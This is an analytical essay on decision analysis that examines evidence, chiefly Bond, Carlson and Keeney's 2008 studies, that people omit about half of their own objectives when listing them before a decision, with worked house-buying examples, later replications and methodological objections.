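# How People Fail to List Their Own Objectives Before a Decision, and How to Help Them

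## Objectives and their place in a decision

Decision analysis studies how people can choose better, mostly by breaking a choice into parts and working through them in turn. One part is what the decision maker wants. Decision analysts call each such want an objective, and most of their methods start from a list of objectives that the decision maker supplies. Nobody seems to have checked whether people can supply that list until Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list their objectives for their own choice of school or internship. The students left out about half of the objectives that they later picked from a prepared list, and they judged the missing ones nearly as important as those they had written down. Architects, financial advisers and others who act on what people say they want may well be working from similarly incomplete lists.

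### Objectives, alternatives and attributes

An objective is something a person wants to achieve through a decision. Bond and colleagues give the example of a summer holiday, where the objectives might be to see a new part of the country, spend time on outdoor activities and keep the cost down. Other writers use "criteria" or "goals" to mean much the same thing. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney recommends writing every objective as a verb and an object, because the verb makes clear which direction is better. A vague concern with "water quality of an aquifer" then becomes "avoid pollution of the aquifer".

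An alternative is an option the decision maker can choose. An attribute measures how well an alternative meets an objective. In *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017), a buyer compares five houses on cost, closeness to the city centre, character and size. The attributes are the price in pounds, the zone of the city (A, B or C), a yes or no for character, and the floor area in square feet. The buyer cares about closeness and measures it by the zone, a fact that anyone can read off the estate agent's sheet.

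Attributes are harder to find when the objective is less tangible. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, worked on the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. People on campus wanted little disturbance to daily operations, which the researchers measured by the number of truck deliveries a year. They found no natural unit for "regulatory burdens", so they used a score from 1 to 7 that experts assign. Keeney and Gregory (2005) complain that people usually give too little thought to choosing attributes, and ask that an attribute be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A bad attribute can undo the work of naming the objective, because the decision maker will end up pursuing whatever the attribute measures.

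### Fundamental and means objectives

A fundamental objective is one that the decision maker wants for its own sake within the decision at hand. A means objective matters because it helps to achieve another objective. Bond and colleagues give the example of two people choosing a course of study who both write down "increase my knowledge". One wants the knowledge only because it will bring a pay raise, so it is a means to the fundamental objective "increase my salary". The other enjoys knowing the subject, so for that person it is a fundamental objective. Because the two kinds cannot be distinguished by wording alone, Bond and colleagues counted them together in their studies.

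Means objectives often form chains. In Keeney's example of an oil pipeline, following the authorized safety procedures helps ensure sound construction, which helps prevent accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths and less damage to the environment, and they keep the pipeline running, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue.

The distinction matters when scoring options. If the planners rate each possible pipeline on both construction quality and expected loss of life, they count some of the same lives twice, since good construction is valuable largely because it saves lives. Keeney therefore keeps means objectives out of the evaluation. They are still worth writing down because each one suggests possible actions. A planner who has noted "ensure quality construction" can start thinking about inspections.

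### The additive value model

Once there is a list of objectives, the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, which Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe as the standard model:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a), or in short V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here *a* is an alternative, and *i* runs over the *n* objectives on the list. vᵢ(a) is a score for how well *a* does on objective *i*, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. wᵢ is the weight of that objective, and the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. V(a) is the overall value of *a*, and the decision maker should prefer the alternative with the highest V.

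A weight measures the value of a swing, the improvement from the worst level to the best on one objective, rather than the objective's general "importance". Morton argues that asking whether money matters more than lives has no meaning until someone says how much money and how many lives. To find the weights, he has the buyer imagine owning a house that is worst on everything and a fairy godmother who offers to improve one feature at a time. The buyer first wants the price cut from £220,000 to £120,000. Compared with that cut, moving from the outermost zone to the innermost is worth 0.85 times as much, 200 extra square feet 0.5 times, and character 0.3 times. Dividing each value by their total, 2.65, gives weights of 0.38 for price, 0.32 for zone, 0.19 for size and 0.11 for character.

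The table has Morton's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| House | Cost | Closeness | Character | Size | V, all four objectives | V, closeness forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.67 | **0.65** | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | **0.81** |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
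| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

With all four objectives House 2 wins, as a good all-rounder. Now suppose that the same buyer, with the same tastes, simply does not think of closeness when writing the list. The sum then runs over three objectives, and the result is exactly what it would be if the buyer had considered closeness and given it a weight of zero. The other weights still have to add up to 1, so they grow to fill the space, and the weight on cost rises from 0.38 to 0.56. House 3 now wins, in the zone furthest from the centre. The buyer never decided that location was worth nothing. (An omission need not change the winner. Had the buyer forgotten size instead, House 2 would still have come first.)

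The finished calculation does not show whether the buyer forgot a missing objective or considered and dismissed it. Dismissing an objective can be reasonable. Morton advises leaving out any on which the alternatives do not differ, however important it may be. For example, a firm that cares about climate change can ignore it when choosing between two designs for a computer program if neither affects the climate. Someone can question that judgement, whereas forgetting an objective involves no judgement to question. Analysts usually vary the weights and scores to see whether the ranking holds, but this does not reveal a forgotten objective because they can only vary the weights of objectives on the list.

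The weighted sum is not always the right formula. Smith and Dyer explain that, with three or more attributes, it can represent a person's preferences only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, which means that trade-offs among some of them do not depend on the levels of the rest. Morton's house buyer might like a nearby park or a swimming pool, but care little about the pool if there is already a park. Adding separate points for each would then be a mistake. Morton suggests replacing both with what the buyer wanted them for, somewhere to exercise, which substitutes a more fundamental objective for two means objectives.

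In other cases the formula has to change. Health economists multiply the length of a life by its quality, because perfect health is worth nothing if it lasts zero years. Smith and Dyer describe a subtler problem with scoring. Analysts commonly ask about one attribute by itself, such as which level of health would give half the improvement from 0.2 to 1.0. A person who values a life in proportion to its quality times the square root of its length would answer 0.6, but the additive model needs about 0.45. So the scores in a weighted sum can be wrong even when every objective is included. Changing the formula doesn't correct for a forgotten objective, because an analyst who multiplies but leaves out a factor still treats the alternatives as equal on it.

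Morton asks that the list cover everything the decision makers and stakeholders care about but also be short, because every entry takes time. Lists vary widely in length. Smith and Dyer mention a US Air Force study that used 134 attributes to compare 43 systems, while Bergup and colleagues ended with 11. A list can reasonably be short because people deliberately cut it, but not because they never thought of the other objectives.

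### Starting from values or from alternatives

Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst who co-wrote the 2008 studies, had argued for years that people take the steps of a decision in the wrong order. When something calls for a decision, they look for a solution, and they usually take the first one that comes to mind if it will do (Keeney, 2021). Otherwise they collect a few more and ask how these differ. Keeney calls this alternative-focused thinking. In *Value-focused thinking*, Keeney (1992) describes the opposite habit of working out one's objectives first, then using them to create and judge alternatives. In his MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, he argues that it is backward to begin with alternatives because they matter only as means to what one values.

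A choice can be no better than the best alternative under consideration, and a person who only compares the available options tends to notice only the objectives on which they differ. If none of the five houses has a garden, a buyer comparing them is unlikely to think about gardens. A buyer who has already written down "have somewhere to grow vegetables" will see that all five fail, and may look for a sixth. An objective that doesn't help rank the current alternatives can be the most useful one for finding a better alternative.

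Keeney gives the example of air pollution standards. People who draft them have usually focused on parts per million of various pollutants. He says that if they had asked the people affected what they cared about, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs, and could have judged the possible standards by their effects on those.

One objection to starting with objectives is that many people find out what they want by looking at the available options. Keeney partly accepts this. He thinks it is useful to go back and forth between objectives and alternatives, but insists that the objectives should lead. He makes his case mostly by argument and example. Bond and colleagues cite evidence from León (1999), who found that value-focused thinking gave people a more inclusive picture of a decision than starting from the alternatives did. This result seems modest compared with the claim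 that the method leads to better decisions.

The Bochum project is an example of "objectives first" in practice. Bergup and colleagues interviewed 16 people, including energy managers, students and members of a climate initiative, about their objectives, and used a prepared list to jog their memories. After the interviews, they used a computer model to generate 691 possible energy systems. Modellers usually vary technologies or regions to get a diverse set of systems, but Bergup and colleagues chose which parts of the system to vary according to their effect on what the interviewees cared about. In a second round, most of the same people stated their preferences, which the researchers used to rank the results.

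Working in this order also makes a complete list more important. A missing objective will distort the comparison of alternatives, as it did for the house buyer, and will narrow the search for alternatives too.

### Can people list what they want?

According to Bond and colleagues, researchers and advisers generally assumed that people who know enough about a subject can list their objectives for a decision in it. This seems plausible because nobody is better placed than a buyer to say what the buyer wants from a house, even if the buyer doesn't know what it will cost to heat. Keeney warned in the chapter *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) that a complete list of fundamental objectives takes creativity, time and hard thinking, but a reader could still take this to mean that anyone who tries hard enough can produce one.

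In a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, Benjamin Franklin wrote that some choices are hard chiefly because "all the reasons pro and con are not present to the mind" together. One set comes to mind at one moment and another set later, when the first is "out of sight". Bond and colleagues extend this thought from reasons to objectives. The extension is fair, since a reason in favour of an option is normally an objective that the option serves.

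If Franklin was right, neither diligence in a single sitting nor knowledge of the subject will be enough for people to list all their objectives. Someone could sincerely hold an objective and still not write it down because they were thinking of something else, but they should recognize it when they see it. Bond and colleagues built their studies around this possibility. They chose decisions that participants had recently made or were still making, so that ignorance of the subject could hardly explain a short list. After participants had listed their own objectives, the researchers gave them a longer list.

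## Measuring what people leave out

### List, check, match

Bond and colleagues followed the same four steps, with small changes, in each of their three studies. The order matters because participants have to write their own list before they see anything that could remind them of objectives to include.

First, each participant writes down every objective that seems relevant to the decision. This is the unaided list. In the first study the researchers asked MBA students to imagine that they were planning to do an MBA and had not yet picked a school. The page had 19 blank lines, lettered A to S, so nobody was likely to run out of room. (The longest list had 14 entries.)

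Participants then go through a master list of about 30 objectives that someone facing this decision might have, and check every one that matters to them. The researchers wrote the first master list by brainstorming and talking to former MBA students. Its items ranged from "personal growth potential" to "availability of electives".

In the third step, matching, participants compare the items they have just checked with their own list. When a checked item matches an objective they wrote, they copy that objective's letter next to it. Checked items with a letter are self-generated objectives, while those without one are recognized objectives, which the participant agrees matter but had not listed. Unchecked items are ignored.

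The matching need not be one to one. Someone who wrote "good for my career" may put that entry's letter beside several items, and two entries on the unaided list may match the same item. The researchers left the matching to the participants. That makes sense because only the writer knows what "good location" was supposed to cover, but it also means that participants judge for themselves how much they left out.

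Finally, participants rank their ten most important checked objectives or rate the importance of each one on a scale. Without this step the counts would mean little, because people might be leaving out only trivial objectives.

### The missed share

The missed share is the number of recognized objectives divided by the number of all checked objectives:

missed share = recognized / (self-generated + recognized)

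Bond and colleagues report the two counts rather than this ratio, but the ratio makes it easier to compare studies whose master lists differ in length.

Take an imaginary student, Priya, who is choosing a summer internship. She writes down six objectives. Then she sees the 29 items that the researchers used in their third study, checks 13 of them, and matches her own entries to the checked items like this:

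| Priya's unaided list | Checked items she matches to it |
|---|---|
| A. Get a full-time offer | Could lead to a full-time offer |
| B. Earn good money | Pays well |
| C. Learn something new | Teaches new skills; adds to knowledge of an industry |
| D. Stay near my family | Is in a specific location |
| E. Work somewhere people have heard of | Is at a respected company |
| F. Avoid wearing a suit | None |

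That makes six self-generated objectives. The other seven checked items have no letter beside them, so they are recognized objectives. Priya wants the internship to be enjoyable and challenging, to let her meet interesting people, to bring her useful contacts, and to give her a project of her own. She also wants it to help her choose next year's courses and to show whether the field suits her in the long run. Her missed share is 7/13, or 54%.

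A single person's missed share is a crude measure. If Priya decides that "learn something new" also covers choosing next year's courses, she writes one more letter on the page and her missed share falls to 6/13, or 46%. If she is instead less strict and ticks three more items, it rises to 10/16, or 63%. Averaging over many people smooths out random slips like these, but it doesn't correct for a habit that most of them share.

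The missed share leaves out objectives that are not on the master list. Priya's wish to avoid a suit is a real objective that she thought of unaided, but it is not on the list, so it is not counted. Participants in the first study had an average of 1.8 such objectives, and counting them as self-generated would lower that study's missed share from 56% to 49%. Objectives that neither Priya nor the researchers thought of are also left out, and any that she would have endorsed make the true share higher than the measured one. The first study's master list was incomplete, and the researchers later added three items that several participants had written in by hand, including the school's ranking.

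### The three studies

In the first study, the researchers recruited 84 full-time MBA students from eight universities on the US East Coast at an annual charity event, promising to donate $5 for each participant. The packet took about 15 minutes, and 62 students filled it in correctly. On average, they listed 7.4 objectives for choosing an MBA program and checked 13.6 of the 28 on the master list. They had listed 6.0 of the checked objectives themselves and recognized the other 7.6 from the master list.

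The second study was a class exercise in a weekend program for executives, and 70 of the 102 students gave usable answers. The decision was the same, and the master list had grown to 31 items. The main change was to the rankings. In the first study, students had ranked their objectives right after the matching, with their own letters still on the page. They might have favoured their own entries to look competent, or because they assumed that whatever came to mind first mattered most. They might also have noticed how much they had missed and moved those items up. So in the second study, students only circled their top ten, and about a week later the researchers e-mailed each of them those ten to put in order. By then the students should have been less sure which ones they had come up with themselves. On average, they had matched 6.6 checked items to their own lists and recognized 7.7.

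Both groups had already chosen a school, and someone looking back may remember the objectives that the chosen school served. The third study avoids this problem because its participants had not yet made their decision. The researchers wrote to about 250 first-year MBA students while most were interviewing for summer internships, and excluded anyone who had already accepted one. Thirty-three volunteered, for $20 and a chance at a $100 gift certificate, and 28 finished.

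These students also had much more time. The researchers told them to think about their internship objectives repeatedly over a week before sending in their lists, encouraged them to consult other people, and sent a reminder after about three days. The researchers then built the master list of 29 items partly from the students' lists, which should have made it easier for the students to find their own objectives on it. Even so, the students had listed an average of only 6.8 of the items they checked, and recognized another 7.9 only when they saw the master list.

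| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 of 84 | 70 of 102 | 28 of 33 |
| Decision | MBA program, already chosen | MBA program, already chosen | Summer internship, still open |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Items checked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| **Missed share** | **56%** | **54%** | **53%** |
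| Did not list their most important objective | 10% | 35% | not measured |
| Did not list at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not measured |
| Importance, self-generated against recognized | not compared as averages | average rank 5.1 against 5.8 (1 is best) | average rating 7.4 against 6.8 (9 is best) |

The missed shares in the table come from dividing the averages, so they are not quite the same as the average of each person's own share. All three are above one half. The 2008 paper's abstract gives the omission as "nearly half", though its text gives over half for the second and third studies. The follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), summarizes the result as "up to half", which is too weak for an average that reached 56%, since some individuals must have missed a good deal more. "About half" seems the fairest description.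 Recognized objectives outnumbered self-generated ones by more than chance would easily produce only in the first study, and even there the unmatched entries would shift the balance back toward self-generated ones.

People differed a lot around these averages. The test statistics in the paper imply that the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average, was about 4.6 recognized objectives in the first study and 5.3 in the second. With an average of 7.6, it was not unusual for a student to recognize only three objectives or as many as twelve.

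In the third study, students had a week to reflect, a reminder and permission to ask around, and they still missed about half of their objectives. That was close to the share missed in the earlier studies, but it isn't enough to conclude that a week of reflection doesn't help. The third study had no comparison group that wrote its lists on the spot, and its decision, students and master list all differed from those in the earlier studies.

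### How important the missed objectives were

A simple count gives every checked objective equal weight, but the rankings show that the unaided lists were better than the missed share suggests. In the first study, recognized objectives made up 56% of everything students checked, but about 40% of their top ten and only 28% of their top five. Nine in ten students had written down the objective they later ranked first. People do seem to think of their most important objectives more easily, but not reliably, since 71% of students had failed to list at least one of their top five, and a typical student had missed between one and two of them.

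The result looks worse in the second study, where 35% of students, after the week's delay, ranked first an objective they had not listed. Bond and colleagues take this as a sign that students in the first study ranked their own entries too high because they did so immediately. That may be right, but the second study also used different students, whose unaided lists were shorter (5.9 entries on average), so the delay may not be the reason.

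The rankings may also be noisy. On average, 3.8 of the ten circled objectives were recognized ones, so if the students had ordered their ten at random, a recognized objective would have come first about 38% of the time, which is very close to the actual 35%. This could mean that people care about both kinds equally, or that they are rather haphazard when they rank ten fairly similar things in an e-mail a week later. The average ranks, 5.1 and 5.8, differ by more than chance would easily explain, so the students were not simply guessing, but the 35% is weak evidence by itself. Eleven of the 70 students had listed every one of their top ten.

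In the third study, the researchers asked students to rate every checked objective from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important) instead of ranking them. As before, students did this by e-mail about five days after the matching. The researchers also added two objectives to each person's list, one of them bogus. The bogus objective, "Allows me to mentor other employees", was not on the master list, no student had mentioned it, and it is an odd thing to want from a summer internship. Students rated it 2.9 on average, so they were not just giving every objective a high rating.

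The other extra, "Helps me improve my communication skills," served as a baseline. It was on the master list, but only five students had checked it, so most of the people who rated it had already passed it over. It still received a rating of 4.7, close to the middle of the scale.

If a reasonable objective that most people ignored gets 4.7, the useful part of the scale starts at about 4.7, not at 1. Self-generated objectives, at 7.4, were 2.7 points above this baseline, and recognized ones, at 6.8, were 2.1 points above it. The objectives people missed therefore had a little under four fifths of the margin of those they listed. "Nearly as important" is still a reasonable summary, though the gap is somewhat bigger than it looks from the raw ratings.

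None of these ratings is a weight in Morton's sense, because the students did not say how much the internships available to them differed on each objective.

### Lost packets and loose matches

More than a quarter of the people who took part do not appear in the results. The researchers excluded 22 packets from the first study because students had not completed them correctly. In the second, 17 students did not finish the master list and another 15 did not circle their top ten. Five of the 33 volunteers in the third study dropped out. Bond and colleagues do not compare these people with the rest. Students who skip instructions might also write shorter lists, which would raise the share of objectives missed, or check fewer items, which would lower it. The losses are probably not large enough to overturn the result. If the 22 excluded students in the first study had missed only half as large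 a share as the others, the share for all 84 would still be about 49%.

We also don't know how the 33 volunteers in the third study differed from the roughly 217 students who did not reply. The invitation advertised the study as help with the decision, which may have attracted the most diligent students or those least sure what they wanted.

The matching is a bigger worry, because every count depends on it. The researchers accepted every match participants made, and some were very generous. One student matched an entry about having a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers to the chance to interact with senior managers. Another matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. A third matched a good chance of a full-time offer to finding out whether the field was right for them. Generous matching treats objectives that participants merely recognized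 as if they had thought of them unaided, so their original lists look more complete than they were. The totals are also evidence of generous matching, because students in the second study wrote 5.9 entries on average and matched them to 6.6 items, so a fair number of entries must have been matched to more than one item.

Bond and colleagues say that removing only the most doubtful matches would make their results stronger. They do not publish such a recount, so readers cannot tell by how much.

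The procedure can also err in the opposite direction, because some items on the master list for internships are hard to tell apart. "Enhances my resume" is very close to "Improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". A student who had written "improve my CV" might put a letter beside the first and check the second without giving it a letter. The second would then count as missed, although the student had in effect already listed it. This probably happened less often than the generous matches did, because participants handed out letters so freely. But the missed share still depends on how finely someone divides the master list, which matters a great deal for the later studies.

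### Repeating the procedure elsewhere

The evidence for the figure of one half comes from 160 business students, all thinking about their own education or careers, and a case in which Keeney interviewed twelve executives of a software company. There has been surprisingly little work on whether the figure holds for other people and other decisions.

Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, surveyed 71 stakeholders online in five real decisions about regional wastewater systems in Switzerland. Participants came up with 3.3 objectives on average by brainstorming, compared with 12 when they had a master list. When brainstorming, they consistently missed objectives that they later considered important. About 11% failed to list the one they considered most important, close to the 10% in the first study of business students.

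The objectives people brainstormed fell into 2.9 categories on average, and those they produced with a master list fell into 5.3. The number of categories did not quite double, while the number of objectives more than tripled. The master list therefore gave people both whole topics they had not considered and more detail on each topic, with roughly two objectives per category instead of one. Whether the added detail counts as "missing" from the first list depends on how strict one wants to be. For example, a person who writes "clean water" and later checks two items about water quality has not obviously forgotten anything.

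Only one test published since 2020 seems to have used the same sequence of unaided list, master list and rating. Wyss, Inauen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, worked with 21 people in Switzerland: seven women with a body mass index of 30 or more before pregnancy, nine midwives and five obstetricians. In workshops and interviews, each participant first wrote down in silence what childbirth care for such women should achieve. They then saw a master list of 18 objectives, which the researchers had drawn from the medical literature, and picked any important ones they had not thought of. One to three days later, they rated the objectives from 0 to 4.

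On average, participants thought of 4.33 fundamental objectives unaided and recognized another 1.05 on the master list. An average of 18% of each person's objectives came only from the master list, about a third of the share among the business students. Individual shares ranged from 0 to 71%.

Wyss and colleagues suggest that people in this field already agree on what good childbirth care looks like, which makes the objectives easier to think of. This is plausible because midwives and obstetricians work with these aims every day, whereas a student chooses a business school once.

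But their way of counting would have produced a lower figure anyway. They sorted what participants wrote into eight broad fundamental objectives instead of scoring the 18 items separately, and counted an objective as self-generated if a participant had written anything that belonged under it. One of the eight, a positive experience of care, covered half of the master list: dignity, privacy, confidentiality, being well informed, having a say in decisions, freedom from stigma, and three more. All 21 participants got credit for this objective. A woman who wrote only "privacy" and then picked the other eight items from the master list would have missed nothing under this objective. In the 2008 procedure she would have had one self-generated objective and eight recognized ones, unless she interpreted "privacy" broadly enough to cover some of the others.

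So the 18% and the 50-odd percent do not measure the same thing, and the difference between them is weak evidence that midwives know their own objectives better than MBA students do. Sorting the 29 internship items from the 2008 studies into eight broad groups, such as pay, learning and future employment, would presumably lower the share that students missed too, though nobody has published the calculation.

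Even on this lenient count, people left out important objectives. Participants rated low complication rates for the mother and for the baby highest overall, yet three of the 21 people thought of each one only when they saw the master list. Ten people listed a good start to bonding and breastfeeding themselves, and eight others recognized it only on the master list. The procedure also missed some gaps because, as with Priya's suit, it could not count the omission of an objective that was not on the master list. One participant thought of sparing the staff physical strain, which the researchers adopted as one of the eight objectives, but nobody else could recognize it because the master list did not include it.

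Wyss and colleagues report that participants had significantly more objectives after seeing the master list than before. But the second total includes the first, so it could not have been smaller, and one extra pick each by a handful of people would be enough to create a difference. They also found no significant difference in importance between self-generated objectives (3.17) and recognized ones (2.80). With so few participants, some of whom recognized nothing, this is only weak evidence that the two kinds matter equally. Relative to the length of the scale, the gap is slightly wider than the significant one in the internship study. Participants in the Swiss wastewater decisions also rated their own objectives significantly higher. In general, missed objectives are somewhat less important than listed ones but still well worth having.

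Other recent work starts from the 2008 finding without retesting it. In *Gamifying and evaluating problem structuring*, Aubert, McConville and colleagues (2022) designed a card game to help groups produce objectives for wastewater management, assuming that decision makers often leave out fundamental ones. They tested it on ten students in Uppsala. A proper evaluation would need control groups and a much larger sample, and they suggest that several research teams share the data collection. A straightforward repeat of the 2008 procedure would take far fewer resources. It needs a few hundred people who face the same decision, a master list, and someone other than the participants to check the matches.

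## Whether the missed objectives were people's own

A larger repeat of the 2008 procedure would estimate the share of missed objectives more precisely, but it would not settle what that share measures. Bond and colleagues believe the students held the recognized objectives all along but saw the decision too narrowly to think of them. The students may also have barely tried to list their objectives, or checked items on the master list because checking is easy. More seriously, the master list may have given them objectives they did not have when they started.

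### Low effort

Students may have stopped writing early, since a 15-minute packet at a charity event gave them little reason to continue. Bond and colleagues reply that, if so, the students who listed the fewest objectives should have recognized the most. In the first study, the correlation between the two counts was slightly positive (r = 0.18) and not distinguishable from zero.

This reply doesn't work, because people also differ in how many objectives they have. Suppose one student has 10 objectives, another has 20, and both get bored halfway through listing them. The first lists 5 and recognizes 5, while the second lists 10 and recognizes 10. Low effort explains every missed objective here, yet the correlation is positive. Bond and colleagues also point out that nearly all students listed some objectives they later left out of their top ten, which suggests they kept going after the obvious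 ones. But people don't necessarily think of their objectives in order of importance, so a student who stopped early could have listed minor ones too.

Seagate Software, a company that the disk-drive maker Seagate assembled from about a dozen acquisitions in the 1990s, provides better evidence against low effort as the explanation. Keeney talked with each of 12 executives for about an hour, asked them about customers, shareholders and other groups they might have overlooked, and sent them their lists to correct. Although they had a real stake in the answer, they listed on average only 14 of the group's 39 specific objectives, or 36%. Some of the objectives an executive didn't list may not have been their own, though. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted, but nobody had each of them check the 39 items individually, and an executive may go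 along with a colleague's objective in a meeting without holding it.

Effort seems to explain part of the gap. When Bond and colleagues told students in 2010 that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, and asked them to think a little more, the students added nearly three objectives each. So the 2008 students probably could have listed more than they did. This weakens the claim that people are unable to list their objectives, but not the idea that the objectives were their own, because someone who stops too soon leaves out things they do want.

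### Checking items to look thorough

A more damaging possibility is that students checked items they did not care about in order to seem thoughtful. Bond and colleagues call this improbable because participants in all three studies were anonymous. That is hard to reconcile with the second and third studies, where students ranked or rated their objectives by replying to personal e-mails, and the second study was also a class exercise. The researchers may well have removed the names afterwards, but the students had little reason to feel anonymous when they answered.

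The first study involved no e-mail, so the claim is more believable there, and that study had the highest missed share of the three. This is some evidence that vanity was not driving the result. Students also didn't have the master list when they wrote their own, so anyone keen to impress the researchers should have started with a long unaided list. (Checking a box is much less work than thinking of an objective, so this argument only goes so far.)

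Bond and colleagues add that students would hardly have rated objectives highly if they had checked them only to make a good impression. The five-day delay before the ratings makes this more convincing, because the wish to impress may have faded by then. But the e-mail listed the objectives that the student had already called relevant, plus two others, so a student who wanted to be consistent could rate them highly without remembering the earlier answers.

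### Recognition without a right answer

A critic might say that the 2008 studies merely rediscovered what anyone who has taken a multiple-choice exam knows, that recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. If so, that supports Bond and colleagues, since people can only recognize what they already have in memory. It also makes the finding less surprising but no less useful, because people facing a decision normally have to rely on recall.

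The students may not have "recognized" the objectives they checked as ones they already had. In a memory experiment, people study a list of words and later pick them out from a longer list that also contains new words. The experimenter can then count how often people wrongly claim to remember a new word. Without the new words, a person who said yes to everything would get a perfect score. The 2008 master lists had no such decoys, and nobody had a record of what each student wanted beforehand. A student could have checked an objective because they wanted it and had forgotten to write it down, or because it sounded sensible.

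The bogus objective about mentoring was no substitute, because the researchers added it only after students had finished checking objectives. We cannot infer from its low rating how often students would have checked it, let alone how often they would have checked a more plausible item that they did not care about.

We can work out how much this matters. In the first study, students matched 6.0 of the 28 items to their own lists, which left 22, and they checked 7.6 of these. Let *h* be the number of the 22 that a student really held, and *f* the share of the others that the student checked anyway. If students check everything they hold, then

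7.6 = h + f(22 − h), so h = (7.6 − 22f) / (1 − f)

| Share of irrelevant items checked anyway (f) | Objectives really missed (h) | Idle checks | Corrected missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 0 | 56% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 1.6 | 50% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 40% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 6.2 | 19% |

At 35%, no missed objectives would be left. The result holds with a little idle checking but not with a lot, and no study measured *f*.

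Few students in the third study checked the item about communication skills, though it was a sensible one, so they were not checking everything that sounded good. But the researchers chose that item partly because few people had checked it, so its low rate was not typical. Evidence from 2010 is less reassuring. Bond and colleagues gave other MBA students a 28-item master list for choosing a program, and those students checked 18.0 items on average, compared with 13.6 in 2008. The students were different, and the wording of the items may have been too, but a third more checks for the same decision suggests that people's threshold for saying "this matters to me" can shift a good deal.

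The importance ratings give a rough estimate of how many recognized objectives were idle checks. If students rated their idle checks 4.7, like the communication item, and the objectives they had really missed 7.4, like the ones they had listed, then about 22% of recognized objectives must have been idle checks to give the average of 6.8. Removing these lowers the third study's missed share from 53% to about 47%. The objectives they had really missed were probably somewhat less important than the listed ones, in which case fewer than 22% were idle checks.

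This estimate assumes that students gave low ratings to objectives they had checked but didn't really hold. A student who checked "is challenging" because it sounded like the right thing to want might well rate it 8 five days later for the same reason, and the rating would not show that the objective wasn't the student's own. The missed share is therefore probably a bit lower than the published counts imply, but it would be small only if this happened often.

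The ratings also didn't reflect how much the available internships differed, so they are not weights in Morton's sense. A student could rate "is enjoyable to do" at 9 and lose nothing by forgetting it if all the internships on offer were equally enjoyable. So "nearly as important" describes what students care about in general, not what would have decided their choice, though this doesn't affect whether the objectives were their own. Bond and colleagues don't address this problem with the ratings, but they say they have no direct evidence that missing objectives leads to worse decisions. They could have asked students how much it would matter to move from the worst to the best internship they could realistically get.

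### How finely the list is divided

The objectives on the internship list overlap, although the 2010 article describes the master list as "mutually exclusive". Five of the 29 items concern learning: new skills, leadership skills, communication skills, knowledge of an industry, and a structured training program. A student who wrote "learn a lot", checked all five and matched the entry to one of them would have missed four objectives. If the list had contained a single item about learning, the same student would have missed none.

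Bond and colleagues reply that students could match a general entry to as many items as it covered. That would solve the problem if students had done so, because splitting an item in two would then add to both counts. But in the first study they listed an average of 7.4 objectives, of which 1.8 matched nothing, so about 5.6 entries matched 6.0 items, barely more than one item per entry. Students were often generous about what counted as a match, but they do not seem to have matched many single entries to several items. A more finely divided list would therefore probably have raised the missed share.

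In the Swiss wastewater decisions, the same answers looked much less complete when Haag and colleagues counted single objectives than when they counted categories. Brainstorming alone missed nearly three quarters of the single objectives that people produced with a master list, but about 45% of the categories. Analysts have no agreed way to choose the right level of detail. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for building a hierarchy of objectives, the tree in which analysts sort detailed objectives under broader ones.

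Grouping objectives into broader categories shrinks the gap, but people still leave out whole topics. In 2010, Bond and colleagues sorted each master list from the 2008 data into four broad categories. In the first study, students had on average only 0.58 self-generated objectives in the category where they had the fewest. Because each student's count is a whole number, at least 42% must have had none in that category. On average, they had checked about three items in it. A student who listed nothing about life outside the classroom, for example, and then checked three items about it had missed more than finer distinctions within objectives already listed.

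The share of objectives people missed would be easier to interpret if researchers gave similar people facing the same decision master lists that divided the objectives more or less finely. The lists they used had 28 to 34 items, which is too narrow a range to show much, and the longest was for a different decision, choosing a dissertation topic.

### Held all along, or made on the spot

All of these explanations assume that there is a fact about what a student wanted before seeing the master list. Many psychologists doubt this. In 1991 Baruch Fischhoff described situations in which people may have no ready-made preference to report. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues that for important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, careers and homes, people often construct their preferences while answering the question. Slovic writes that preferences are "not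 simply read off some 'master list'", meaning a list in the person's head. He borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Bond and colleagues are like the first umpire, because they assume that people have objectives but may perceive them badly. Slovic thinks the third umpire is closer to the truth.

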